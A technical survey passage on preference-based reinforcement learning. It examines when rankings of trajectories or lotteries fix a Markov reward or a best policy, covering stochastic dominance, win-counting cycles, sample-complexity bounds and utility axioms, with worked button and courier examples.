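The alternative to adding memory is to accept a Markov reward that fits imperfectly. Drago and colleagues find the closest one with a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints. For a strict ranking with trajectories numbered from best to worst, the program is

$$\begin{aligned} \eta^* = \min_{u,\,r}\ & \lVert u - Br \rVert_2^2 \\ \text{subject to}\quad & u(i+1) \le u(i) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \\ & u(1) = 1, \quad u(|T|) = 0. \end{aligned}$$

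The vector $r$ lists the reward for each combination of step, state and action. The matrix $B$ has one row per trajectory, with a 1 for each combination that the trajectory contains, so $Br$ lists the returns. The program finds a utility and a Markov reward together, making the utility as close as possible to the reward's returns. The utility must fit the ranking, run from 0 to 1 and keep neighbours in the ranking at least $\varepsilon$ apart. If a Markov reward can express such a utility exactly, $\eta^*$ is zero.

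Drago and colleagues eliminate $r$ with the standard least-squares formula, $r = (B^\top B)^{-1} B^\top u$. They state that the inverse exists when the program includes all trajectories, but this is false for two or more steps. In the button example, with the trajectories in the order LL, RR, LR, RL and the columns in the order first L, first R, second L, second R,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

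The first two columns add up to a column of ones, and so do the last two. The columns are therefore linearly dependent, and $B^\top B$ has no inverse. The same happens with any longer horizon, since every trajectory contains exactly one action at each step. Adding 1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second changes no return, so the best $r$ is never unique. Replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse gives one of the equally good solutions and leaves the value of $\eta^*$ the same.

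Consider the impossible ranking LL, RR, LR, RL with a minimum gap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The program fixes $u(LL) = 1$ and $u(RL) = 0$. The returns of a Markov reward must satisfy $u(LL) + u(RR) = u(LR) + u(RL)$, and the squared distance from any utility to the nearest such returns is

$$\frac{\bigl(u(LL) + u(RR) - u(LR) - u(RL)\bigr)^2}{4} = \frac{\bigl(1 + u(RR) - u(LR)\bigr)^2}{4}.$$

This is smallest when RR and LR are as close as the program allows, so $\eta^* = 1.1^2/4 = 0.3025$.

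Drago and colleagues then bound the harm from using the approximate reward. For a strict ranking, Theorem 6.1 implies that a policy that is optimal for the fitted reward loses at most $2\sqrt{\eta^*}$ in expected utility. The fitted return of any single trajectory differs from its utility by at most $\sqrt{\eta^*}$, so replacing the utility with the fitted returns changes the value of any policy by at most the same amount. This error can occur twice, once for the best policy and once for the policy that the fitted reward selects.

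In the example, the bound is $2 \times 0.55 = 1.1$. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 and the bound is uninformative. It would still be uninformative with a smaller gap, because for this ranking it equals $1 + \varepsilon$. The proof contains a tighter version that uses the largest single error. Here the error is 0.275 on each of the four trajectories, which limits the loss to 0.55.

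What the fitted reward does is less clear, because the program has many solutions. Only the gap between RR and LR matters for the error, so the pair can sit anywhere between the other two trajectories. The table shows the two extreme solutions, which have the same error:

| Trajectory | Utility, middle pair low | Fitted return | Utility, middle pair high | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
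| RR | 0.2 | −0.075 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| LR | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 1.075 |
| RL | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |

In the first solution, the fitted reward still ranks LL first, so a robot that maximises it does what the owner wants, even though RR drops from second place to last. In the second solution, LR ranks first, so the robot presses two different buttons. The fit switches from the first solution to the second when the utility of RR rises above 0.55. Just above that point, LR has a utility of about 0.45 and the robot loses about 0.55, which is almost equal to the tighter bound.

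Other impossible rankings are much easier to approximate. For the ranking LL, LR, RR, RL, the program can raise LR to 0.9 and lower RR to 0.1, which makes $\eta^*$ only 0.01 and the bound 0.2. The fitted reward is higher when L is pressed first and doesn't depend on the second press, so LL and LR tie, and a robot that picks LR loses 0.1.

Even a small bound may understate the loss, because it is measured on a utility that the program chose for being easy to fit. Pressing LR instead of LL lowers utility by 0.2 in the table's second solution, but by 0.9 in the first. Both utilities agree with the owner's ranking, so the ranking can't be used to determine which is right.

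## Does a ranking of trajectories settle which policy is best?

If transitions are deterministic and the agent can see the start state before it acts, the ranking settles which policy is best. From any given start state, every utility compatible with the ranking is highest for the same trajectory, so the agent can follow that trajectory even if the start state is random. Randomising its actions cannot help, because that only shifts probability to trajectories that rank no higher.

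The policy may have to depend on the step number. If the owner of the button-pressing robot ranks LR first, the robot must press L and then R, even though its state never changes.

Writing a single reply to a known message is deterministic in this sense, since each word the writer chooses is added to the text. A conversation is not deterministic, because the other person's answers are uncertain.

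### Why chance makes a difference

When outcomes are uncertain, choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over trajectories. Drago and colleagues give an example with three trajectories, where $\tau_1$ is the best and $\tau_3$ the worst. These could be a courier delivering a parcel early ($\tau_1$), delivering it late ($\tau_2$) and losing it ($\tau_3$). Under policy $\pi$, the parcel arrives early or late with probability 0.5 each. Under policy $\pi'$, it arrives early with probability 0.8 and gets lost with probability 0.2.

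| Utilities of early, late, lost | Average under $\pi$ | Average under $\pi'$ | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 3.2 | $\pi'$ |
| 4, 2, −2 | 3 | 2.8 | $\pi$ |

Both utilities are consistent with the ranking, but the better policy is different under each. The average utility of $\pi'$ minus that of $\pi$ is 0.3 times the utility gap between early and late, minus 0.2 times the gap between late and lost. So $\pi'$ is better if the second gap is less than 1.5 times the first. Noiseless comparisons of the three trajectories cannot determine the ratio of the two gaps, even when repeated.

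A ranking of trajectories can fail to settle which policy is best only if it has at least three ranks. If every trajectory is either a success or a failure, every utility function compatible with the ranking gives a higher expected utility to the policy with the higher chance of success.

### Policies that are better under every compatible utility

Some pairs of policies come out in the same order whatever the utility. Drago and colleagues define $\pi$ as weakly dominating $\pi'$ if its average utility is at least as high under every compatible utility, and as strictly dominating it if the average is always higher. There are infinitely many compatible utilities, but for a total order one short test covers them all. Number the trajectories from 1 (best) to $N$ (worst), and let $d_\pi(i)$ be the probability that $\pi$ produces trajectory $i$. Then $\pi$ weakly dominates $\pi'$ exactly when

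$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_\pi(i) \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\pi'}(i) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

The policy $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ if, for every $n$, the chance of getting one of the top $n$ trajectories is at least as high under $\pi$ as under $\pi'$. The dominance is strict if the chance is higher for at least one $n$. For total orders, this is first-order stochastic dominance, which economists have used to compare risky prospects since the 1960s, although Drago and colleagues present their concept of dominance as new.

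The proof takes a few lines. Let $D_n$ be the left-hand sum minus the right-hand sum. A trajectory's utility equals the utility of the worst trajectory plus all the gaps between the two, and the gap between places $n$ and $n+1$ counts whenever the outcome is in the top $n$. The difference in average utility is therefore

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \bigl(u(n) - u(n+1)\bigr)\, D_n.$$

All the gaps are positive. If no $D_n$ is negative, the difference cannot be negative either. If some $D_k$ is negative, we can choose a utility with a gap of 1 between places $k$ and $k+1$ and tiny gaps everywhere else, which makes the whole sum negative. (Drago and colleagues use a utility with no gaps elsewhere. This would tie trajectories that the order ranks strictly, so it is not compatible, but tiny gaps repair the argument.)

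Their second example has four trajectories and two policies with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1):

| Chance of a trajectory in the | $\pi$ | $\pi'$ |
|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| top 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| top 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Neither policy dominates the other. With utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, $\pi$ has the higher expected utility by 0.2. With utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 1, avoiding the worst trajectory matters most, and $\pi'$ has the higher expected utility by 0.4. A total order over trajectories thus gives only a partial preorder over policies.

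Dominance can fail to rank two actions even when the odds are very lopsided. Suppose a safe action always leads to the middle of three trajectories, while a gamble leads to the best with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. Neither action dominates the other for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, whether the gamble succeeds 99.9% or 0.1% of the time.

Longer rankings make dominance rarer. If we draw two lotteries over $N$ ranked trajectories independently and uniformly at random, the chance that one dominates the other is $2/N$. We can prove this by writing the $N$ differences $d_\pi(i) - d_{\pi'}(i)$ around a circle. They add up to zero, and exactly one starting point makes all the running totals before the last one positive. Each starting point is equally likely to be that one, so $\pi$ dominates with probability $1/N$, and so does $\pi'$. One lottery therefore dominates the other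 in half of all pairs when there are four trajectories, but in only one pair in 512 for the 1,024 trajectories of a robot that presses ten times. Policies in a real environment are not random lotteries, so dominance may be more common among them.

Drago and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it, so the safe action, the gamble and every way of randomising between them are all optimal. They suggest that future work look for less demanding notions of dominance, for instance by considering only some of the compatible utilities. In the courier example, it would settle the choice to know that the utility gap between "late" and losing the parcel is less than 1.5 times the gap between "early" and "late". But this is a judgement about lotteries, the subject of the expected-utility axioms, and someone has to supply it in addition to the ranking.

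*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* applies a similar test to rewards for single steps when the designer knows their order but not their sizes. For each reward level, the test computes the expected number of steps on which a policy receives at least that reward, with later steps discounted. If all episodes have the same length and one policy's count is at least as high as another's at every level, it is at least as good whatever the sizes of the rewards. With five reward levels, this test needs five numbers per policy, while the test on trajectories needs one for each trajectory.

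For policies that the test leaves unranked, the same paper considers minimax regret, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. With the courier's utilities scaled from 0 to 1, choosing $\pi$ can lose up to 0.3 in utility if late is almost as bad as lost. Choosing $\pi'$ can lose up to 0.2 if late is almost as good as early. Minimax regret therefore selects $\pi'$. An owner who knows that losing a parcel is far worse than delivering it late would prefer $\pi$, but the ranking does not contain that information.

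### When some trajectories are incomparable

For a partial order, Drago and colleagues prove that $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ exactly when it passes the test for every linear extension, meaning every total order that agrees with the partial one (Theorem 5.3). There can be up to $N!$ linear extensions. Drago and colleagues had no polynomial-time method for checking dominance and conjectured that the problem is hard.

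However, a standard algorithm can check whether $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$. A set of trajectories is closed if, for each member, it also contains every better trajectory. The top $n$ trajectories of any linear extension form a closed set, and every closed set arises this way. So $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ exactly when every closed set is at least as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi'$. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this holds exactly when the lottery of $\pi'$ can be turned into that of $\pi$ by moving probability only from worse trajectories to better ones. Checking whether such a transfer exists is a maximum-flow problem, which takes polynomial time in the number of trajectories, but long tasks have too many trajectories for this to be practical.

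Suppose the owner wants each button pressed once and cannot compare LL with RR. A robot that tosses a fair coin for each press does this with probability 0.5, and one that presses L with probability 0.6 each time does it with probability 0.48. Yet the first policy does not dominate the second, because it avoids RR with probability 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the second. A utility that puts LL just below LR and RL would favour the second policy. Choosing the first button at random and then pressing the other one dominates both policies, since it always gives one of the two best trajectories.

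### Counting wins

Another rule compares policies by running them against each other. Under this rule, $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ if

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') > P(\tau' \succ \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a run of $\pi$ and $\tau'$ is an independent run of $\pi'$. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, adopted it as a natural way to extend preferences from trajectories to policies. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as popular. It requires no utility, and one can estimate it directly by showing people pairs of runs.

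The rule can compare any two policies, although they may tie. It agrees with strict dominance wherever that applies, because moving probability to better trajectories can only raise a policy's share of wins. In the courier example, which dominance does not settle, a run of $\pi'$ beats a run of $\pi$ with probability 0.4, loses with probability 0.2 and otherwise ties, so $\pi'$ is better under this rule. It would still be better if the lost parcel contained a donor heart, because the rule gives narrow and wide wins the same weight.

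This rule is reasonable for some purposes. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* points out that it suits competitive settings, where the goal is to finish ahead of the opponent, and that an average may be a poor guide for an agent that faces a decision only a few times. A smaller problem with the rule is that it treats incomparable trajectories as tied.

### Policies that beat one another in a circle

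The rule can produce cycles even when the trajectories have a strict ranking. Suppose there are nine trajectories with scores from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three policies that each produce three of them with equal probability:

| Policy | Scores of its trajectories | Winning pairs against the next policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 of 9 against B: 2 and 4 beat 1, and 9 beats all three |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 of 9 against C: 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three |
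| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 of 9 against A: 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 both beat 2 and 4 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner, a policy that beats every other policy in more than half of the comparisons. All three policies have an average score of 5, so they would tie if the scores were utilities. Raising the best trajectory's utility from 9 to 20 would make A the best on average but would not change the result of any comparison.

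Stanisław Trybuła proved in 1961 that when three policies form such a cycle and their runs are independent, the probabilities of each policy beating the next cannot all exceed about 61.8%.

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when an agent is supposed to maximise a hidden reward, comparing individual runs can favour the policy with the lower average reward. In the paper's first example, one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but an annotator who always picks the run with the higher reward will prefer the second policy's run 90% of the time.

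Their Proposition 1 states that such noiseless comparisons can also produce a cycle of policies. The proof uses an environment with two steps, in which the first action determines the chances of each reward:

| First action | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| $a_1$ | 0.02 for certain | 0.02 |
| $a_2$ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

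Here $a_1$ beats $a_0$ 80% of the time, $a_2$ beats $a_1$ 60% of the time, and $a_0$ beats $a_2$ 52% of the time. The action with the highest average, $a_2$, narrowly loses to $a_0$. The most lopsided win is $a_1$'s over $a_0$, even though $a_1$ has by far the lowest average.

The rewards in the example put all the trajectories in order, and only the policies form a cycle. Xu and colleagues at one point describe this as intransitivity between trajectories, and Drago and colleagues place the result outside the scope of their model for that reason. But because the trajectories are ordered, applying the win-counting rule to the model of Drago and colleagues leads to the same problem.

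Busa-Fekete and colleagues deal with cycles by counting how many other candidates each policy beats. These counts always give a ranking, possibly with ties, but adding or removing a candidate can change the ranking. In the example with nine trajectories, each policy beats exactly one other, so all three tie.

Buffet and colleagues mention quantiles as another criterion. For example, one could compare policies by their median trajectories. This uses only the ranking and cannot produce a cycle, because the ranking already orders the medians. The medians of A, B and C are 4, 6 and 5, so B comes first. But somebody has to choose the quantile, and that choice can change which policy comes first. For the courier, the outcome one tenth of the way up from the worst is "late" under $\pi$ and "lost" under $\pi'$, which favours $\pi$. Three tenths of the way up, it is "late" under $\pi$ and "early"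 under $\pi'$, which favours $\pi'$. A policy weakly dominates another exactly when it does at least as well at every quantile.

### An assumption that restores a best policy

Xu and colleagues avoid cycles by making an assumption about policies. If $\pi_1$ has a higher average return than $\pi_2$ from some state, then a run of $\pi_1$ from that state must win with probability at least

$$\tfrac12 + C_0\,\bigl(v^{\pi_1}(s) - v^{\pi_2}(s)\bigr),$$

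where $v^\pi(s)$ is the average return of $\pi$ from state $s$ and $C_0$ is a positive constant. The policy with the highest average return then beats every policy with a lower one, so it is the Condorcet winner. The assumption rules out both of the reward examples above by definition, so what matters is when it is realistic.

Xu and colleagues prove that it holds in two cases (Proposition 2). In the first, the environment is deterministic and annotators pick the better trajectory with a fixed probability above one half. Each policy then produces a single trajectory, so comparing policies means comparing trajectories. In the second, the environment may be random, but the probability of preferring a trajectory must increase linearly with its advantage in return. A policy's win rate then depends only on the difference in average returns. For example, if an advantage of 1 guarantees a win, the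 policy with a 10% chance of earning 1 beats the policy that always earns 0.01 with probability 0.545.

Xu and colleagues add that the assumption holds under the Bradley–Terry model, but this is true only if the model describes comparisons between policies. It usually describes comparisons between trajectories, and then the assumption can fail when annotators are too reliable. Suppose two trajectories differ in return by 0.1. If annotators pick the better one about 73% of the time ($\beta = 10$), the gamble wins 53% of its comparisons with the sure 0.01. If they pick the better one almost every time ($\beta = 100$), the gamble wins only 34%. Its win rate falls below 50% at $\beta \approx 22$, where annotators pick the better one about 90% of the time. Occasional mistakes on close pairs help because they make narrow wins count for less.

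Under their assumption, Xu and colleagues give the first algorithms for this kind of learning that provably find a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of comparisons. The simpler algorithm uses a simulator that can start from any state and works backwards from the last step. In each state, it tries two actions, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and has an annotator compare the two runs. A dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options from noisy pairwise comparisons, selects the actions to try.

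The number of comparisons needed is of the order

$$\frac{H^2\,|S|\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|S|}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss in average return, on a scale where the best possible average is at most 1, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. This bound needs one more condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If three policies have different average returns, the best must beat the worst at least as clearly as it beats the middle one, and at least as clearly as the middle one beats the worst.

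For 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a loss of 0.1, the formula gives four million comparisons, ignoring the logarithm and constants. The lower bound that Xu and colleagues cite is smaller by a factor of $H^2$, which gives 40,000 comparisons. Both bounds are polynomial, unlike the number of trajectories, but four million comparisons is far more than most projects could collect from people. The omitted constants include $C_0$, which measures how clearly annotators detect differences between policies. Halving $C_0$ quadruples the number of comparisons.

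Without a simulator, the agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it. A second algorithm, PEPS, gives the agent an artificial reward for getting there. The number of comparisons it needs can be of the same order, or it can take fewer steps in the environment but need more comparisons. In the example, that would mean about ten times as many comparisons.

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS against two earlier methods in a small grid world and in randomly generated environments, with simulated annotators who followed the Bradley–Terry model. PEPS did better overall in both. When the annotators made almost no errors, it almost always found the best policy in the grid, which Proposition 2 explains because the grid has no random transitions. The random environments lacked that guarantee, but PEPS still outperformed the other methods there by more than two standard deviations.

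*Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2023) instead assumes that preferences between trajectories follow a generalised linear model. This family of models includes Bradley–Terry with returns that are linear in known features. The total loss of the paper's algorithm over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The algorithms of Xu and colleagues can work backwards because their assumption applies from every state. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues) compares policies using a family of criteria that includes the win-counting rule, and working backwards fails for these criteria in general. For decision trees, *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) proves that finding the best deterministic plan under these criteria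 is NP-hard, but that finding the best plan takes polynomial time if the agent may randomise.

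## When do preferences over uncertain outcomes come from a reward function?

A policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so ranking only the trajectories leaves many policies unranked. The Direct Preference Process instead compares the lotteries themselves. A reward function can reproduce these comparisons only if they meet certain conditions. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the conditions under which preferences between lotteries amount to maximising the average of some utility. Later papers added the conditions under which this utility can be split into rewards for single steps.

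### Four axioms and a utility

Let $pA + (1-p)C$ stand for the lottery that follows lottery $A$ with probability $p$ and lottery $C$ otherwise. The courier's parcel can again arrive early, arrive late or get lost, from best to worst. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

- Completeness: $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$. The owner must be able to compare a late delivery with a gamble that has a 90% chance of early delivery and a 10% chance of loss.
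- Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$. An owner who prefers the 90% gamble to a late delivery, and a late delivery to a 50% gamble, must prefer the 90% gamble to the 50% one.
- Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \preceq B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \preceq pB + (1-p)C$. Suppose customers cancel one order in ten before the courier leaves. This must not change which of two routes the owner prefers.
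- Continuity: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, then for some $p$ the lottery $(1-p)A + pC$ is exactly as good as $B$. Some gamble between early delivery and loss must be exactly as good as a late delivery.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend independence in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by imagining that the chance event has already happened but nobody has seen the result. In the example, if the customer has cancelled, the route makes no difference, and if not, the owner faces the original choice. So the possibility of a cancellation gives no reason to switch routes.

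The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility $u$ such that

$$A \preceq B \iff \sum_\tau A(\tau)\,u(\tau) \le \sum_\tau B(\tau)\,u(\tau),$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under $A$. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) provides a computer-checked proof.

The utility comes from break-even probabilities. Early delivery is assigned a utility of 1 and loss a utility of 0. If the owner finds a late delivery exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of early delivery and a 30% chance of loss, the break-even probability is 70% and late delivery has a utility of 0.7. This extra judgement settles the choice that the ranking left open in the previous section. The policy that delivers early or late with equal probability has an average utility of 0.85, while the one that delivers early 80% of the time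 and otherwise loses the parcel averages 0.8. If the break-even probability were below 60%, the second policy would be better.

It also explains why the utility is now fixed up to scale and shift. The break-even probability is a ratio of two gaps:

$$\frac{u(\text{late}) - u(\text{lost})}{u(\text{early}) - u(\text{lost})}.$$

Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves this ratio unchanged, but squaring them can change it. Squaring 0, 0.7 and 1 gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which rank the three outcomes in the same order but imply a break-even probability of 49% instead of 70%. If people rank only sure outcomes, their rankings fit both sets of utilities equally well.

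### From a utility to rewards

The theorem allows each trajectory to have a utility unrelated to the others. A reward that depends on the whole history can always reproduce these utilities, but a Markov reward often cannot. Bowling and colleagues identify the additional condition that a Markov reward requires, temporal γ-indifference.

Choices between lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another. Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ by the same amount as $C$ is better than $D$. Then the utilities satisfy $u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)$, so a fair coin toss between $A$ and $D$ is exactly as good as one between $B$ and $C$. Lotteries with unequal odds can express that one difference is, say, half as large as another.

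The new axiom uses this to describe the effect of putting a step $t$ in front of a history. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery that begins with $t$ and continues with $A$. For every step there must be a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

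where $\sim$ means "exactly as good as". In other words, starting with $t$ multiplies the gap between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the two lotteries are fair coin tosses between $A$ and $B$, and the person does not mind which of the two has to wait until after $t$.

By the Markov reward theorem (Theorem 4.1), preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility that gives the empty history 0 and satisfies

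$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and history $h$. The main step of the proof takes one line. Let $B$ be the empty history, call the utility of the single step $r(t)$, and multiply the utilities of both sides of the axiom by $1 + \gamma(t)$. What remains is this formula. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

To check the axiom with numbers, suppose the button-pressing robot earns 2 for L and 1 for R, with a discount of 0.5 for both. The weights in the axiom are then two thirds and one third. Let $t$ and $A$ both be a press of L, and let $B$ be a press of R. The utilities are $u(LL) = 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$ and $u(LR) = 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$. The two sides agree:

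$$\tfrac23 \times 3 + \tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac73 = \tfrac23 \times 2.5 + \tfrac13 \times 2.$$

An owner who wants the same button pressed twice violates the axiom. The formula gives

$$u(LL) - u(LR) = \gamma(L)\,[u(L) - u(R)], \qquad u(RL) - u(RR) = \gamma(R)\,[u(L) - u(R)].$$

For this owner, the first difference would have to be positive and the second negative. But both are the same number multiplied by a discount, and discounts can't be negative, so the differences can't have opposite signs. Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the two-state example in which the agent should use each action once.

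If the axioms hold, a person can specify a reward with few answers. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the utility of each single step $t$ and of the same step taken twice. The utility of the single step is its reward, and the discount is $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$. With ten states and four actions, that makes 81 histories, including the empty one. Merge sort ranks them with at most 440 comparisons, and seven more comparisons per history find each break-even probability to within 0.01. The total is about 1,000 answers, however long the trajectories are. The discount formula fails when a step's reward is zero, but one can then put that step before a different history.

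These would be strange questions to ask an annotator, though. For some, the annotator would have to judge whether taking a single step is better than a 37% chance of one history and a 63% chance of another. The axioms also cover histories of every length, so the annotator would have to compare a long history with a short one, or with nothing happening at all. This is why the theorem determines everything about the reward except its scale, while comparisons of full trajectories leave potential shaping undetermined.

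### Discounts above 1 and other variants

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had derived a similar formula from preferences over different objects. Pitis doubts that trajectories alone are suitable objects of preference. If a trajectory risked entering a dangerous region but happened to avoid it, it is unclear whether to judge it by what happened or by what could have happened. Judging it by what could have happened requires an assumption about how the agent would have behaved in that region. Pitis therefore has people compare pairs of a state and a policy, which leave all the uncertainty unresolved.

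Three axioms are added to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Under the first, policies that behave identically from a state are equally good there. Under the second, events in the very distant future hardly matter. The third and most important, dynamic consistency, requires the preference between two plans for the future to be the same just before and just after the agent takes an action. The utilities before and after the action then represent the same preferences over plans, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they can differ only by a scale factor, which is the action's discount, and a constant, which is its reward.

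This argument allows the discount to be 1 or more at some steps, as long as later outcomes are discounted in the long run. For example, a "double points" round in a quiz show multiplies the importance of everything after it by 2. Pitis's example is a walker on one of three parallel paths along a cliff, who can jump down a level but not climb back up. Walking the low, middle or high path forever is worth 100, 0 or 50 respectively, and Pitis also assigns values to four routes that involve jumps. With a fixed discount, no reward on the three states fits all seven values. At $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards that fit five of the values give −30 and −20 for the other two, which are the wrong values and in the wrong order.

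Pitis proves that an ordinary reward function can still give the optimal policy and its values correctly, and that for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one does (Theorem 6). That function may rank other policies incorrectly, which matters because agents rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh return to lotteries over trajectories and replace Pitis's extra axioms with one axiom, memorylessness. It requires that the preference between two lotteries starting from the same state not depend on how the agent reached that state. The table shows how this and related conditions restrict the utility of a step $t$ followed by a trajectory $\tau$.

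| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of $t$ followed by $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$, with $m(t) > 0$ |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(\tau)$, with $0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$ |
| Additivity: the past stays irrelevant even when the lotteries are parts of larger gambles | $r(t) + u(\tau)$ |
| Path-obliviousness: only the start and end states matter | $\varphi(\text{end}) - \varphi(\text{start})$ |

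Memorylessness allows a person to prefer a trajectory with two bad halves to one with two good halves, but additivity does not. Suppose the first half is worth 2 if it goes well and 1 if it goes badly, and the second half is worth 5 or 4. Suppose also that the second half's value is multiplied by 0.1 after a good first half and by 1 after a bad one. Two good halves are then worth 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, and two bad halves are worth 1 + 1 × 4 = 5. Memorylessness still holds because the person prefers a good second half after either first half.

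Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if $\gamma(t)$ may be any non-negative number (Theorem 6.1). Strictly, the equivalence requires $\gamma(t)$ to be positive. A discount of zero makes everything after $t$ equally good, as when $t$ ends the episode, and the original form of memorylessness doesn't allow that. Shakerinava and colleagues later added an exception for such steps.

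### Best policies without a reward

A best policy may exist even when no reward function fits a person's preferences. Colaço Carr and colleagues study when some policy is optimal after every history that can occur.

Completeness and transitivity are not enough (Proposition 14). In the counterexample, the agent acts twice, choosing $a^0$ or $a^1$ each time. The first observation is always 0, and later ones are 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Let $h$ be the history in which the agent picks $a^0$ and then sees another 0. The preferences rank lotteries by a score. If a lottery contains only trajectories that begin with $h$, its score is the average number of times the agent picks $a^1$. Otherwise, its score is minus that average.

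At the start, no policy can guarantee that $h$ will happen, so the best plan is never to pick $a^1$, which scores 0. Picking $a^1$ only after $h$ scores −0.5. But once $h$ has happened, every remaining trajectory begins with it, so picking $a^1$ scores 1 and picking $a^0$ scores 0. The best plan at the start therefore requires picking $a^0$ after $h$, when $a^1$ is the better action, so no policy is optimal at both points.

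A more familiar goal creates the same conflict. Bowling and colleagues mention an agent that wants a high average reward but dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose it scores each lottery by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores $1.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The best plan at the start therefore requires the agent to choose 0 if it receives 1. But once it has received 1, choosing 1 again gives a certain total of 2, so the agent would rather abandon its plan.

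Both examples violate a weak form of independence that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, which requires that if $A \preceq B$, then $pA + (1-p)C \preceq pB + (1-p)C$. Full independence also requires the converse. Under consistency alone, mixing in $C$ can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

If the preferences over lotteries form a total preorder and satisfy consistency, an optimal policy exists, and it doesn't need to randomise (Theorem 15). One can construct it by backward induction:

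1. After each history that leaves one decision, compare the lotteries that the actions lead to, and choose an action whose lottery is at least as good as all the others. There are finitely many actions and the preorder is total, so such an action exists.
2. Go back one decision. Each action now leads to a random mix of the histories from step 1. Assume the agent will follow the choices made there, compare the resulting lotteries, and again choose a best action.
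3. Continue in this way to the start.

To see why this works, take any other policy and replace its later behaviour with the choices from the procedure, one branch at a time. If the branches $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equally likely and the procedure improves them to $B_1$ and $B_2$, consistency gives

$$\tfrac12 A_1 + \tfrac12 A_2 \ \preceq\ \tfrac12 B_1 + \tfrac12 A_2 \ \preceq\ \tfrac12 B_1 + \tfrac12 B_2.$$

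So no replacement makes the whole lottery worse. Replacing the policy's current choice, even a random one, with the best action doesn't make it worse either. With a reward, this procedure is ordinary dynamic programming, but the argument doesn't use numbers. However, the policy may have to depend on the entire history.

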